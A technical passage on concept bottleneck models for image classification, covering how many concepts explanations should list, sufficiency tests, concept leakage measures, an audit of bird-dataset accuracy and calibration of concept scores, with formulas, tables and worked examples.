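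Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, argue that shortening only the displayed list of concepts, and not the computation, does not give a faithful explanation, because three earlier models changed between 49% and 98% of their predictions when pruned to five concepts per class. They recommend training the final layer so that each class has only a few non-zero weights. This also removes concepts from the computation, but by class rather than by photo, so a concept with zero weight for a species does not count toward that species' total in any image.

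### Counting the concepts a model uses

To compare models at the same level of sparsity, Srivastava and colleagues define the *number of effective concepts*, or NEC. With $C$ classes and a weight $W_{r,j}$ from concept $j$ to class $r$,

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{W_{r,j} \ne 0\},$$

which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. The bird's species has eight. They report accuracy at an NEC of five, a number they chose so that a user could inspect every concept behind a decision without much effort. To reach it, they start with a sparsity penalty strong enough to give the sparsest weights and relax it step by step. They take the layer closest to the target and remove its smallest weights until the count is exact.

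Limiting a model to five concepts per class can lower its accuracy considerably. On the 200-species bird task, the model of Oikarinen and colleagues scored 53.5% at an NEC of five, compared with an average of 69.1% over six levels from 5 to 30. The model of Srivastava and colleagues scored 75.8% on both measures. De Santis and colleagues attribute much of this result to leakage. The Srivastava model's detectors learn each concept only from images of the classes assigned to it, so they can learn the class instead of the concept, and random words work about as well as concept names.

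De Santis and colleagues also object to counting weights. With three classes, an NEC of five leaves room for at most 15 concepts in the whole model, even if the classes are varied. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field. Recognising both may take many concepts, although any one photo needs only some of them. They therefore apply the coverage rule to each image and average the result. If $u^{(i)}_{(s),r}$ is the $s$-th largest absolute contribution to class $r$ in image $i$, the *number of contributing concepts*, or NCC, is

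$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{|D|\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\min\Bigl\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa}u^{(i)}_{(s),r}\ge\tau\sum_{k=1}^{m}u^{(i)}_{k,r}\Bigr\},$$

where $D$ is the set of images. They set τ to 0.95, then train the final layer with penalties of different strengths to reach a chosen average. The table gives accuracy in percent for their model and for the original network without a bottleneck. The last column averages the results at NCC levels of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

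| Dataset | Original network | NCC of 5 | Mean over NCC of 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 76.67 | 73.70 | 74.18 |
| Skin lesions (7 classes) | 79.37 | 72.75 | 75.51 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.15 | 72.18 | 73.64 |

At an NCC of five, the model loses about three percentage points of accuracy on birds, four on ImageNet and between six and seven on skin lesions. Allowing more concepts recovers little on birds. At the same NCC, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues reached only 58.08% on birds and 62.20% on ImageNet, so the accuracy lost by keeping explanations short depends heavily on which concepts the model has.

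The average would be five if half the photos needed two concepts and half needed eight. The formula also averages over every class, including the 199 species that the model didn't choose. For a single photo, the average would still be five if the predicted species needed 24 concepts and the others averaged 4.9. De Santis and colleagues mention that one can compute NCC for the predicted class alone, which would come closer to what a user sees. Even then, the concepts beyond the 95% mark keep their weights and still affect the prediction.

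A model can also use few concepts for each class but a very large number overall. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) count a concept as active for an image if its score is not zero and at least one class has a non-zero weight for it. By that measure, the model of Srivastava and colleagues uses an average of about 3,019 concepts per ImageNet photo at an NEC of five, because the thousand classes use different sets of five. All of these concepts can affect the softmax probabilities, but if two classes have five non-zero weights each, the margin between them depends on at most ten concepts.

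### Limits that depend on the input

To reduce that larger count, Schrodi and colleagues place a selector between the concept scores and the final layer. Their scores are cosine similarities, which are almost never exactly zero, so without a selector nearly every concept acts on every photo. They tried three versions, each with a trainable offset $o_j$ for every concept:

- *ReLU* subtracts the offset from the score and replaces negative results with zero.
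- *JumpReLU* leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds the offset and otherwise sets it to zero.
- *TopK* subtracts the offsets, keeps the $k$ highest results and sets the rest to zero.

With an offset of 0.5 for every concept, ReLU and JumpReLU would each keep six of the bird's eight concepts. ReLU would pass perching shape on as 0.45, and JumpReLU would pass it on as 0.95. The number of active concepts can vary between photos with ReLU and JumpReLU, but is fixed with TopK. TopK ranks concepts by presence, not contribution, but training can adjust the offsets to correct for concepts that are common and uninformative. If the offsets equaled the average scores in the earlier table, the bird's top three would be black throat, orange wing patch and white belly, and perching shape and plain head would drop out.

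On ImageNet, the TopK version kept 42 of 3,000 concepts per photo and reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 79.8% without a selector and 80.9% for the original network. That is a large reduction for half a percentage point, but 42 names are still too many for most displays. In their example charts, Schrodi and colleagues name the five largest contributions and combine the rest in a bar labelled "others", so the charts name fewer concepts than the model used. The number of concepts that share a decision also depends partly on training. Early versions relied too heavily on a single concept, so the researchers switched concepts off at random during training to spread the decision over more of them.

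Du, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, let the number of concepts vary by class. A second network reads the text vector of each concept and produces its weight for every class, which makes it possible to replace the whole concept set without building a new final layer. A function called *sparsemax* then sets many of the weights to zero. For a class with weights $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ and a setting $t$ called the temperature, it finds

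$$k = \max\Bigl\{k' : t + k' s_{(k')} > \sum_{j\le k'} s_{(j)}\Bigr\}, \qquad \xi = \frac{\sum_{j\le k}s_{(j)} - t}{k},$$

subtracts ξ from every weight and replaces negative results with zero. The weights that remain add up to $t$.

For the bird's species, the largest weights are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0. At a temperature of $t = 1$, sparsemax keeps only forked tail and orange wing patch, with new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. At $t = 3$, it also keeps small size and white belly. A higher temperature therefore keeps more concepts, although Du and colleagues describe the opposite effect in their text. Sparsemax drops long bill, which had a weight of −2.0, in both cases. Because the new weights can't be negative, a concept's presence can no longer count against a class.

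Sparsemax acts on the weights, not the scores, so the same concepts remain available for every photo of a species. Du and colleagues learn the temperature during training and compare sparsemax with a plain cut to the 30 most effective concepts. With a ResNet-50 network, sparsemax was more accurate on four of five datasets (66.3% against 61.5% on ImageNet) and slightly less accurate on the fifth. When they swapped in concepts written by GPT-4o without retraining, ImageNet accuracy fell to 26.7% with sparsemax and 16.9% with the plain cut. A soft rule for choosing concepts seems to help, but in their main comparison each class can still use about 30 concepts, far more than a short list can hold.

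### Stopping when the model is confident

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model that decides during each prediction how many concepts to use. It takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder and selects them one at a time with the help of an ordinary black-box classifier, the teacher. Each round adds the concept that best accounts for the remaining error in reproducing the teacher's outputs, which gives the concepts a fixed order.

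The final layer then has to work with any number of them. At each training step, the method draws a length $l$ at random and sets every concept after the $l$-th to zero, a technique called *nested dropout*. At prediction time, the model reads the concepts in order and stops at

$$l^*(x) = \min\Bigl\{\, l : \max_c\, p_c^{(l)}(x) > \gamma \Bigr\},$$

where $p_c^{(l)}(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $c$ after $l$ concepts and γ is the required confidence.

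Two concepts were enough to pass 90% for a photo of a gorilla, and three were enough for a boxer dog. A photo of a polar bear needed five concepts to pass 50% and 14 to pass 95%. These examples were chosen for a figure and are not averages. Across whole datasets, the number of concepts needed also depends on how difficult the task is. On three of the six image datasets, the first 27 concepts or fewer reached 90% of the full selection's accuracy, whereas a skin-lesion task needed 135.

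Whether such a list gives the reason for the prediction depends on what counts as a reason. Unlike a display cut, it leaves out nothing that the final layer used, because the concepts after the stopping point took no part in the prediction. But the order is the same for every photo, so a concept may come early because it is useful across the dataset rather than because it matters for the photo in question.

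With the bird and its closest rival as the only two classes and the weights unchanged, a model that stops at 65% confidence gives different lists depending on the order of the concepts. If the order is small size, white belly, orange wing patch, forked tail, the model is at 50% after each of the first two concepts and stops at 67% after the third. The list then has three names, two of which made no difference to the choice. If orange wing patch comes first, the model stops there, also at 67%. If forked tail comes first, it stops at 66%, before reaching the wing patch. All three lists contain enough evidence to reach the threshold, but none shows that only its concepts could have done so.

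A simple check would be to remove each listed concept in turn and see whether the confidence still passes γ. This would show that small size and white belly are unnecessary, leaving only the wing patch. It would not show that the forked tail would have worked equally well, or that a concept further down the order would have changed the prediction. A model can also be confident for a bad reason. Stammer and colleagues point out that their selection rewards agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the new model will reproduce it.

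### How many concepts people can use

The rules so far choose K based on the model. The best evidence about readers is still the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which people were worse at finding concepts in an image when given 32 concepts than when given 8. The researchers took 32 as an upper limit for a practical explanation. However, finding concepts is not the same as understanding a prediction, and the result doesn't show that five concepts work better than eight. The common choice of five rests mainly on the idea that a person can check that many quickly.

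Schrodi and colleagues also ran a user study, in which participants strongly preferred their explanations to those of Oikarinen and colleagues. The explanations differed in which concepts they used as well as how many were active, so the preference doesn't show which value of K is best. The number of concepts a reader can handle also depends on the task. Stammer and colleagues argue that a person can review the names of a few dozen concepts but not thousands. They are describing someone who audits the model's whole vocabulary and can spend far longer on it than a user spends on one prediction.

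US credit law offers a rough number for K. Regulation B, which covers equal credit opportunity, requires lenders to give the main reasons for rejecting an application. It doesn't set a number of reasons, but the official commentary, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued it in 2011, advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. That advice is about what applicants can use and doesn't establish how many factors determine a credit decision.

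For the bird, covering 80% of the absolute contributions would take four concepts, and covering 95% would take seven. A display can keep the short list and still report the remainder, as the "others" bar does, but the total it shows depends on whether it keeps the signs of the contributions. The four concepts left out of the bird's list have absolute contributions totaling 0.82. If the bar adds them with their signs, the long bill cancels part of the other three and the bar shows only 0.42.

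## What the omitted concepts contribute

Even a correctly ranked list can leave out most of what decided a prediction. One can check this by removing concepts and recomputing the prediction. A set of concepts is *sufficient* if the model makes the same prediction from those concepts alone, and *necessary* if removing them changes the prediction.

Removing a concept means replacing its score with a reference score $r_j$, such as zero or the average over the training photos. If only the concepts in a set $S$ keep their own scores, the total for class $c$ is

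$$T_c(S) = b_c + \sum_{j \in S} w_{c,j}\,a_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_{c,j}\,r_j .$$

$C$ is the full set of concepts. $S$ is sufficient if the class with the highest $T_c(S)$ also has the highest $T_c(C)$. $S$ is necessary if some other class has the highest $T_c(C \setminus S)$.

### Why a high rank guarantees neither

This example reuses the bird photo, with its species and the closest rival as the only two classes and zero as the reference score. With all eight concepts, the species leads its rival by 1.386.

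| Concept | Contribution | Lead with this concept alone | Lead without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange wing patch | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.666 |
| small size | 0.80 | 0 | 1.386 |
| white belly | 0.75 | 0 | 1.386 |
| forked tail | 0.74 | 0.666 | 0.72 |

Small size has the second-largest contribution but is neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction, because it adds 0.80 to both species. The orange wing patch and the forked tail are each sufficient but not necessary, since either one produces the same prediction without the other. The predicted species loses its lead only when both are removed, so someone who removed one concept at a time would conclude that no concept mattered.

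Concepts can also depend on each other. In *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a guitar's strings, which are important for recognising a guitar but don't distinguish it from a violin unless the body is also visible.

Many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose five concepts each add 0.5 to the predicted class's score and 0.6 to a rival's, while 200 others each add 0.01 to the predicted class's score and 0.005 to the rival's. The predicted class wins 4.5 to 4.0, but a top-five explanation would list only concepts that favoured the rival. With those five alone, the predicted class would lose 3.0 to 2.5.

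A negative contribution can decide which species wins without appearing on the winner's list. Suppose a third species has the same weights as the bird's species, except that a long bill doesn't count against it, and has a bias of −0.1. Its total is 3.71, so it beats the bird's species at 3.61. If the long bill's score were zero, the bird's species would win by 3.81 to 3.71. The long bill therefore decides the outcome, but it contributes zero to the winning species' total, so it ranks last by absolute contribution.

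### Pruning to five concepts

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether five concepts per class are enough in practice. They took four models trained on the 200 bird species, kept the five weights with the largest absolute values for each class, and set the rest to zero. They then counted how many predictions changed.

| Model | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | 49.21% |
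| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

VLG-CBM is Srivastava and colleagues' own model, LF-CBM is the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, and LaBo is the *Language in a Bottle* model of Yang and colleagues. LM4CV learns a small set of directions in CLIP's shared space and names each after the nearest phrase written by a language model. Its final layer connects every concept to every class. After pruning, its predictions matched those of the unpruned model on fewer than 2% of the photos, not far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing.

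Five concepts per class are not enough to reproduce the predictions of the three older models. The figure for VLG-CBM is less informative because its final layer, unlike those of the other models, was already limited to an average of five non-zero weights per class, so there was almost nothing to prune.

The experiment also differs from cutting a list for one photo because it selects concepts by class weight, not by their contribution to each photo. In the bird example, forked tail, long bill and orange wing patch have the three largest absolute weights. Pruning to these three would remove small size and white belly, which contribute 0.80 and 0.75, and keep long bill, which contributes −0.20. It would still preserve the whole lead of 1.386 over the closest rival, whereas keeping the three largest contributions would preserve only 0.72. Selecting by contribution could therefore give higher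 or lower percentages than those in the table.

Using zero as the reference also complicates interpretation. If a concept's scores are typically far from zero, deleting its weight shifts a class's total by a similar amount on every photo. Some predictions may have changed because of these shifts rather than because the pruned concepts carried information specific to the photo. Replacing each removed score with the concept's average score would separate the two effects.

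The omitted concepts contribute more in some explanations than in others. De Santis and colleagues print the sum of their contributions as a final line below the listed concepts. For a photo of a bridegroom, their model's five listed concepts contribute a total of 9.48, and the other 2,643 contribute 0.26. For a great grey shrike, the five listed concepts in a variant of VLG-CBM contribute 5.40, and the other 530 contribute 0.85, which is more than either the fourth or the fifth listed concept. These sums are signed, so large positive and negative contributions could cancel out.

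### Searching for the smallest set

One can search for the smallest set of concepts that passes a test instead of fixing K. Li and colleagues describe two such measures, which they credit to an earlier method called ACE. The *smallest sufficient concepts* are the fewest that are enough for the model to make its prediction. The *smallest destroying concepts* are the fewest whose removal ruins that prediction. The bird has two smallest sufficient sets, the wing patch alone and the forked tail alone. Its smallest destroying set contains both, and removing them only produces a tie.

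With 112 concepts there are about $5 \times 10^{33}$ subsets, too many to try one by one. If the final layer is linear, a smallest destroying set is easy to find. For each rival class, the concepts are sorted by how much they add to the predicted class's lead over that rival, then removed from the top until the rival overtakes. The shortest list of removed concepts across all rivals is a smallest destroying set. A smallest sufficient set is harder to find when there are many classes, because the same concepts must keep the predicted class ahead of every rival.

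Li and colleagues propose a related check on a whole ranking. Their concepts are clusters of similar image segments, such as pieces of basketball jerseys. They remove a concept by setting its segments to zero or a baseline value, measure the average drop in the model's output, and divide by the number of segments. They call a ranking faithful if these drops correlate with the scores of the top K concepts.

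In all these tests, removing a concept may create an input unlike any in the training data. If a blank patch covers the throat in a bird photo, the output may change because of the patch's shape and sharp edges rather than the missing throat. Changing a concept's score inside a bottleneck model avoids the patch but can still produce an unfamiliar combination of scores. Suppose two concepts always have the same score, $a$, and their weights are 5 and −4. Together they contribute only $a$ on any real photo. Setting the score of the negatively weighted concept to zero changes the contribution to $5a$, a large effect that could never occur naturally.

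Using the average score or a blurred image makes the input less strange, but one concept's average may still clash with the other concepts' scores. Another check is to remove a random region of the same size and see whether the output changes just as much. Retraining the final layer on the remaining concepts avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it only shows whether those concepts contain enough information for some model, not whether the original model relied on them.

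### What training with few concepts guarantees

As a remedy, Srivastava and colleagues recommend training the final layer to have about five non-zero weights per class. If the display names every concept with a non-zero weight, the list's coverage is 100%, and nobody needs a removal test to show that the class total comes from the listed concepts and the bias.

The guarantee applies only to one class's total. The closest rival class has its own concepts, and it may have lost because one of them scored low. If the display also lists the rival's concepts, it includes everything in the final layer that separates the two classes.

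Training with few concepts thus ensures that the omitted concepts matter little, but not that each name describes what the model detects. De Santis and colleagues give an example from a model they built with the *Discover-then-Name* method, which names each feature after an English word. The model mistook a great grey shrike for a scissor-tailed flycatcher. Its top five concepts were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea", which together added 2.43 to the flycatcher's total, while the other 4,091 concepts added 0.05. The top five account for almost the whole total, but the names "kramer" and "flea" don't describe anything about the bird.

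### How arbitrary directions carry class information

Meaningless names can accompany accurate predictions because concept scores can leak class information that their names don't mention. A small example shows how this works. Suppose a network describes each photo with two internal features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and classifies it well using the total $3z_1 - z_2$. Someone now inserts a concept layer whose directions are arbitrary:

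$$a_1 = 2z_1 + z_2, \qquad a_2 = z_1 + z_2 .$$

They call the two scores "black throat" and "forked tail", although neither direction has anything to do with throats or tails. Subtracting one score from the other gives $z_1 = a_1 - a_2$, and then $z_2 = 2a_2 - a_1$. The final layer can therefore reproduce the original total exactly:

$$3z_1 - z_2 = 4a_1 - 5a_2 .$$

The new model makes the same predictions as the old one. Its explanation would list a black throat as evidence for the class and a forked tail as evidence against it.

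Srivastava and colleagues proved that this works in general. Let the network have $d$ internal features and let the concept layer consist of $k$ directions drawn at random from a normal distribution. If $w$ is the weight vector of any linear classifier on the original features, the best linear layer on the random scores approximates it with an expected squared error of at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

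and zero for $k \ge d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With at least as many random directions as features, one can solve for the features, just as in the example. With fewer, some information is lost, but the class with the highest total may stay the same. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which about half as many concepts as features were enough to preserve the original accuracy.

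The exact recovery requires a dense final layer, which can combine all the scores for every class. Limiting each class to a few concepts should make recovery harder, and Srivastava and colleagues introduced their count of non-zero weights partly to control leakage. The table below gives accuracy in percent with an average of five concepts per class.

| Task and underlying network | Random directions | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
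|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |

In three of the rows, the random directions do far worse than either concept model. On birds with a network trained on birds, however, they beat LF-CBM by 15 percentage points and come within 7 of VLG-CBM. This network's features already separate the 200 species, which probably explains the difference. Each class can also have its own five directions, selected from 512 random ones, and some of the 512 will happen to suit it. High accuracy with five concepts per class is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean anything, at least on this task.

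### Random words in place of concept names

A concept layer can leak even more if its training labels contain information about the class. VLG-CBM's labels do, because an object detector looks for each concept only in photos of the classes it is listed for. If "hooked bill" is listed for only one species, photos of other species never receive the label, whatever their bills look like.

De Santis and colleagues demonstrated the leakage by replacing every concept with a random word. They drew words of three to eight letters from a dictionary and put "bird" in front, so that the detector would mark phrases such as "bird pizza" in at least some photos. On the bird task, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy with both random words and real concepts when an average of about 1.5 concepts covered 95% of the contributions to a class. A list of one or two concepts could therefore cover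 nearly all the contributions even if their names were meaningless.

As a control, the researchers let the detector look for every concept in every photo. Accuracy fell substantially with both real concept names and random words, though the real names did slightly better when few concepts were allowed. The researchers also tried random words in their own method, which never ties a concept to a class during labelling. Real names gave higher accuracy than random words with three to five contributing concepts, but similar accuracy with ten or more.

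The result partly supports short lists, because the meaning of the concepts mattered only when the model had few of them. But De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of concepts does not eliminate leakage. Models trained on random words still performed much better than chance.

### Measuring leakage against true labels

If a dataset has trustworthy concept labels, one can compare the information in the scores with the information in the labels. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure from earlier work called *concept-task leakage*:

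$$\mathrm{CTL}_j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(a_j; y) - I(c_j; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $c_j$ is the concept's true value, $y$ is the class, $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about the class, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If $H(y)$ is 1 bit, and the true value of "black throat" provides 0.2 bits about the class while its score provides 0.5, the leakage is 0.3. A companion measure, *inter-concept leakage*, compares the mutual information between two concepts' scores with the mutual information between their true values.

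Moreau and colleagues trained a classifier of news articles with photos and found that the two kinds of leakage rose together. Concepts that the model detected well had less concept-task leakage. They list several possible causes of leakage: too little supervision of the concepts, a concept set that omits something the task needs, and a final layer of the wrong form. One remedy is to train the final layer on the true concept values, so that it never learns to use the extra information in the scores. This usually lowers accuracy, as it did in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments.

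Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, test whole sets of concepts for leakage. They order the concepts from least to most correlated with the class and take the first $\ell$. They then train one classifier on the predicted scores of those concepts and another on their true labels, and calculate how much better the first classifier performs. The irrelevant concepts at the start should barely help predict the class, so good predictions from their scores suggest leakage. The measure averages the positive gaps over every $\ell$ and scales them so that the maximum is 1.

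On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. VLG-CBM had a leakage score of 0.92, LF-CBM 0.53, and a bottleneck model trained on human labels 0.41, yet all three predicted gender with F1 scores of at least 0.95. On a set of synthetic 3D shapes, LF-CBM also predicted the class accurately despite detecting concepts poorly. Its F1 score for the class was 0.96, but its area under the ROC curve for concept detection was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect. The model trained on human labels scored 0.99 on both.

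VLG-CBM's leakage score of only 0.02 on birds may not contradict the random-word experiment. Debole and colleagues gave every model the same 112 attributes and didn't test random words or the much larger vocabularies that language models generate. Their measure also counts only information beyond what the true labels provide. The standard bird labels are the same for every photo of a species and together identify the species, so a model's concept scores can add little information about it.

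Both measures are limited because they compare the amount of information but not its content. Suppose the score for "black throat" responds to a forest background instead of the throat, and the background happens to provide the same 0.2 bits about the class. The score's concept-task leakage would be zero, even though its name would be wrong.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found the bird dataset in 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models, more than three times as many as any other dataset. They report that some of its concept labels are noisy, missing or subjective. These problems make it hard to tell whether an error comes from the model or the data.

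*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) investigated how much of the accuracy on this dataset the concepts can explain. It compared the species-wide labels that Koh and colleagues created by majority vote with the original annotations of each photo. The two agreed on about 82% of photo-concept pairs, and on just 84% when counting only annotations that people were certain about. A detector that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% against the species-wide labels, so models that score 95% must be predicting what is typical of the species even when it isn't visible.

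The researchers then trained classifiers on the per-photo annotations, without the images. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the species, compared with more than 70% for common concept models. The 37.5% figure is not a strict upper limit, because one person annotated each photo, sometimes incorrectly, and a yes-or-no label omits gradations that a model could detect in the image. Still, the gap is large enough to require an explanation.

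Some of the information that a top-K explanation omits is not in the concept scores. A *concept embedding model* gives each concept an internal vector as well as a visible score, and it can use the vectors to make its prediction. The version that Saralajew and colleagues tested recognised 76.9% of the species, but a linear classifier given only its scores recognised 69.7%. When they trained with per-photo labels, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. Even a list of all 112 concepts and their scores would therefore be an incomplete explanation of such a model's prediction.

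An ordinary bottleneck model had a smaller gap, 72.6% against 69.0%, which may partly reflect differences in training. Rounding its scores to 0 or 1 only lowered the 69.0% to 68.5%. Some researchers use rounding to prevent leakage, but a pattern of zeros and ones can still identify a species when every photo of that species has the same labels.

Most of the class information in the concept scores came from outside the part of the image each concept describes. To show this, Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept detector to small square patches, took its highest response anywhere in the photo, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting scores.

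| Region available to each detector | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With patches of 33 pixels, species accuracy was close to the 37.5% that the annotations support. Training the concepts and the species jointly raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The smallest patches also made genuine shapes and patterns harder to detect, so removing irrelevant clues does not fully explain their low species accuracy. Changing the patch size also meant changing the network, and Saralajew and colleagues do not treat the differences as exact causal effects.

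Saralajew and colleagues accept Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some of the extra information, or leakage, can be harmless, or even necessary for accuracy, if the concept set is incomplete. They object to crediting the accuracy to the named concepts before finding out where it comes from. A user who wants only the right species may not mind that "forked tail" also responds to the shape of the head, but it matters to a user who reads the list as the reason for the prediction.

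Small patches also don't guarantee that a detector responds to the right part of the bird. The researchers checked whether each concept's strongest response fell near the body part in its name. With species-wide labels, this was true for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is the most distinctive part of many species, so a detector can use it as a proxy for any trait the labels assign to those species. With per-photo labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

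Finally, they blurred the part that a concept refers to and compared the effect with blurring a random region, to control for the photo looking unnatural. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores range from −1 to 1, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.437, which was 0.355 more than for a random region. Blurring the head had a much larger effect on head concepts (0.755) than blurring other parts had on theirs (0.135). In the concept embedding model, whose scores range from 0 to 1, the average drop was only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than for a random region. But the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of these tests, so comparing the concept scores before and after would often give little indication of why the prediction changed.

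## Calibration and the comparison of scores across concepts

Ranking concepts by presence score compares numbers from different detectors. In the bird photo, black throat (0.85) makes the top three and small size (0.80) does not. This ranking is justified only if 0.85 from one detector indicates stronger evidence than 0.80 from the other, which may not be true because the two detectors learned from different labels. The ranking of the two concepts can be wrong even if each detector is good at finding its own.

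### What calibration means and how to measure it

Scores from different detectors need a common unit. The natural choice is how often the concept is present at a given score. Let $c_j$ be 1 if concept $j$ is present in a photo and 0 if it is absent. The *reliability curve* of the concept is

$$R_j(s) = P(c_j = 1 \mid a_j = s).$$

The score is *calibrated* if $R_j(s) = s$ for every score $s$ that the detector produces. Among photos where black throat scores 0.85, for example, 85% would show a black throat. On a plot of $R_j(s)$ against $s$, a calibrated detector's curve follows the diagonal. A curve below the diagonal means the scores are too high.

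Few photos have exactly the same score, so in practice one groups photos with similar scores. Here are invented results for one concept and 1,000 photos.

| Photos | Average score | Share with the concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 60% | 0.30 |

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, averages the differences, with larger groups counting for more. With $n_b$ of the $n$ photos in group $b$, an average score of $\bar a_b$ and a share $\bar c_b$ that has the concept,

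$$\mathrm{ECE}_j = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar c_b - \bar a_b\bigr| .$$

For the table, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.09. It is small mainly because the 800 low-scoring photos, where the gap is only 0.05, dominate the average. A top-K list mostly shows high scores, and in the group that averages 0.90, the concept is present only 60% of the time. The upper end of the curve therefore matters more for a list than the ECE does.

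The ECE also depends on how one draws the groups. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, therefore prefer the *empirical cumulative calibration error*, or ECCE. They sort the photos by score and keep a running sum of the label minus the score, divided by the number of photos:

$$D_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(c_{(i)} - a_{(i)}\bigr).$$

The error is the distance between the highest and lowest values the sum reaches. If a detector is calibrated, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel and the sum stays close to zero. If its scores are too high throughout, the sum falls steadily.

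Papers on concept models more often report the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the probability that a random photo with the concept scores higher than a random photo without it. AUC is computed separately for each concept, but a top-K list ranks different concepts' scores for the same photo. Applying any strictly increasing function to one concept's scores leaves its AUC unchanged but can move the concept up or down the list. Scores may therefore not be comparable across concepts even if every concept has a perfect AUC.

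### Shared and separate distortions

Scores can be badly calibrated without affecting the list, because a distortion that all concepts share leaves the ranking unchanged. If every concept has the reliability curve $R(s) = s^2$, for example, a concept that scores 0.9 is present only 81% of the time, but the top K are the same as with calibrated scores. A threshold of 0.5 would be misleading, however, because a concept with that score is present only 25% of the time.

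The list can change when each concept has its own reliability curve. Suppose the curve is $s^2$ for black throat alone, and small size is calibrated. A score of 0.85 for black throat then corresponds to a frequency of 0.72, while a score of 0.80 for small size corresponds to 0.80, so small size should rank higher. Ranking by presence therefore requires the concepts to share one increasing reliability curve, which is a weaker condition than calibration. Calibration is the special case where this curve is the diagonal.

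Qian and colleagues use "calibrated" differently, to mean that scores lie between 0 and 1. Applying $\sigma$ brings scores into that range but doesn't make them match frequencies. If a concept is present in 40% of the photos with a logit of 1.39, it is still present in 40% of them after $\sigma$ turns the logit into 0.80. Applied to CLIP similarities of 0.15 and 0.30, $\sigma$ gives 0.54 and 0.57, which look like probabilities but can't be interpreted that way. Qian and colleagues' conformal guarantee holds even if the scores are wrong, but their "calibrated importance scores" can't be read as frequencies.

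The same argument applies to *temperature scaling*, a common repair that divides every concept's logit by the same number, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit held-out data better. Temperature scaling can reduce the average calibration error but can't correct the order of any list.

### What happens when training gives rare concepts more weight

Detectors are often trained on far more photos without a concept than with it. Researchers count errors on positive examples more heavily to stop the detectors from always predicting "absent". De Santis and colleagues weight each concept's loss by its own imbalance ratio, which distorts each concept's scores differently.

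Consider photos in which the true probability of a concept is $p$, and suppose that positive examples count $r$ times as much as negative ones. If the detector outputs $q$, its expected loss is

$$-\,r\,p\,\log q \;-\; (1-p)\,\log(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $rp(1-q) = (1-p)q$, so the best output is

$$q = \frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}.$$

Without extra weight, $r = 1$ and $q = p$. For a concept present in 5% of photos, the ratio of negatives to positives is 95 to 5, so $r = 19$. If the true probability in some photo is 0.3, the detector outputs 5.7/6.4 = 0.89. A balanced concept with a true probability of 0.80 scores 0.80 and ranks lower, even though it is much more likely to be present. The rare concept would outrank it even at a true probability of 0.18.

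The table applies this to the bird photo, assuming that training weighted every concept by its ratio of negatives to positives. The shares are invented, and the last column gives $p$, found by solving the formula.

| Concept | Share of photos with the concept | Score | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| perching shape | 80% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| plain head | 60% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| black throat | 15% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
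| small size | 70% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| white belly | 40% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
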